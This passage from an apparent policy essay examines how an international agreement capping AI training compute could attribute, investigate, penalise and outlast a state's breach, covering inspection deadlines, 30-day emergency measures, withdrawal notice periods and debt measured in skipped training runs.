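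Inspectors must also establish who was responsible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* asks how they could tell whether a cloud provider or its customer was to blame, and whether the government supported the violator. It suggests reporting requirements, because a host government can reasonably be expected to notice a violation on its territory before foreign inspectors do. A government that promptly reported its own company's breach might owe the repayment without the surcharge.

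The first step should be small and not need the accused state's approval. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists possible steps in order of severity: requests for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, temporary pauses of computing clusters, and partial penalties. Under the MIRI draft, an accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If the council agrees to an inspection, the state must admit inspectors within 24 hours. These deadlines are short enough for the invented breach, but the accused state could veto the inspection.

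An expiry date keeps a temporary measure from becoming permanent. The MIRI draft lets the head of the technical body change training thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. If the same rule applied to suspended licences, a violator with a veto could wait out the 30 days. The parties could instead let a suspension continue beyond 30 days if an agreed number of independent findings supported it, and otherwise end it automatically.

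The agreement must also last long enough for the violator to make up for its breach. Finke recommends a five-year term in which a new organisation works out when states could safely raise the ceiling. If the parties can't agree on its conditions, they may extend the term by two years or let the agreement end. A violator that finished its forbidden run in year four would still owe most of a permitted run when the five years ended.

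Withdrawal creates a similar loophole. With Finke's four months' notice, a violator that announced its departure when it was discovered could leave in month 6, just as it was due to skip its first run. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, so the violator would have to skip two runs before leaving in month 14. It would also have to give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. Finke does not address how states should handle a withdrawal that others consider illegitimate, which is how many view North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An agreement could require a violator to skip its remaining runs even after withdrawing, but the other parties would still need some way to enforce this.

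Even a violator that stays could escape most of the debt if the parties raised the ceiling. If they raised it tenfold after month 12, the remaining 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be only an eighth of one permitted run. The parties could prevent this by recording the debt as a number of full-sized runs.

The MIRI draft requires a state that takes protective actions to publish the conditions for ending them and commit to stopping when the other side meets them. The same rule would suit suspended licences, provided the violator can prove it has met the conditions for restoring them. It can prove that it has handed over the records of the forbidden run, admitted inspectors to the site, let them interview its staff and skipped the agreed number of runs. It should also delete the model, but it cannot prove that no copy survives, so a suspension that required such proof would never end.
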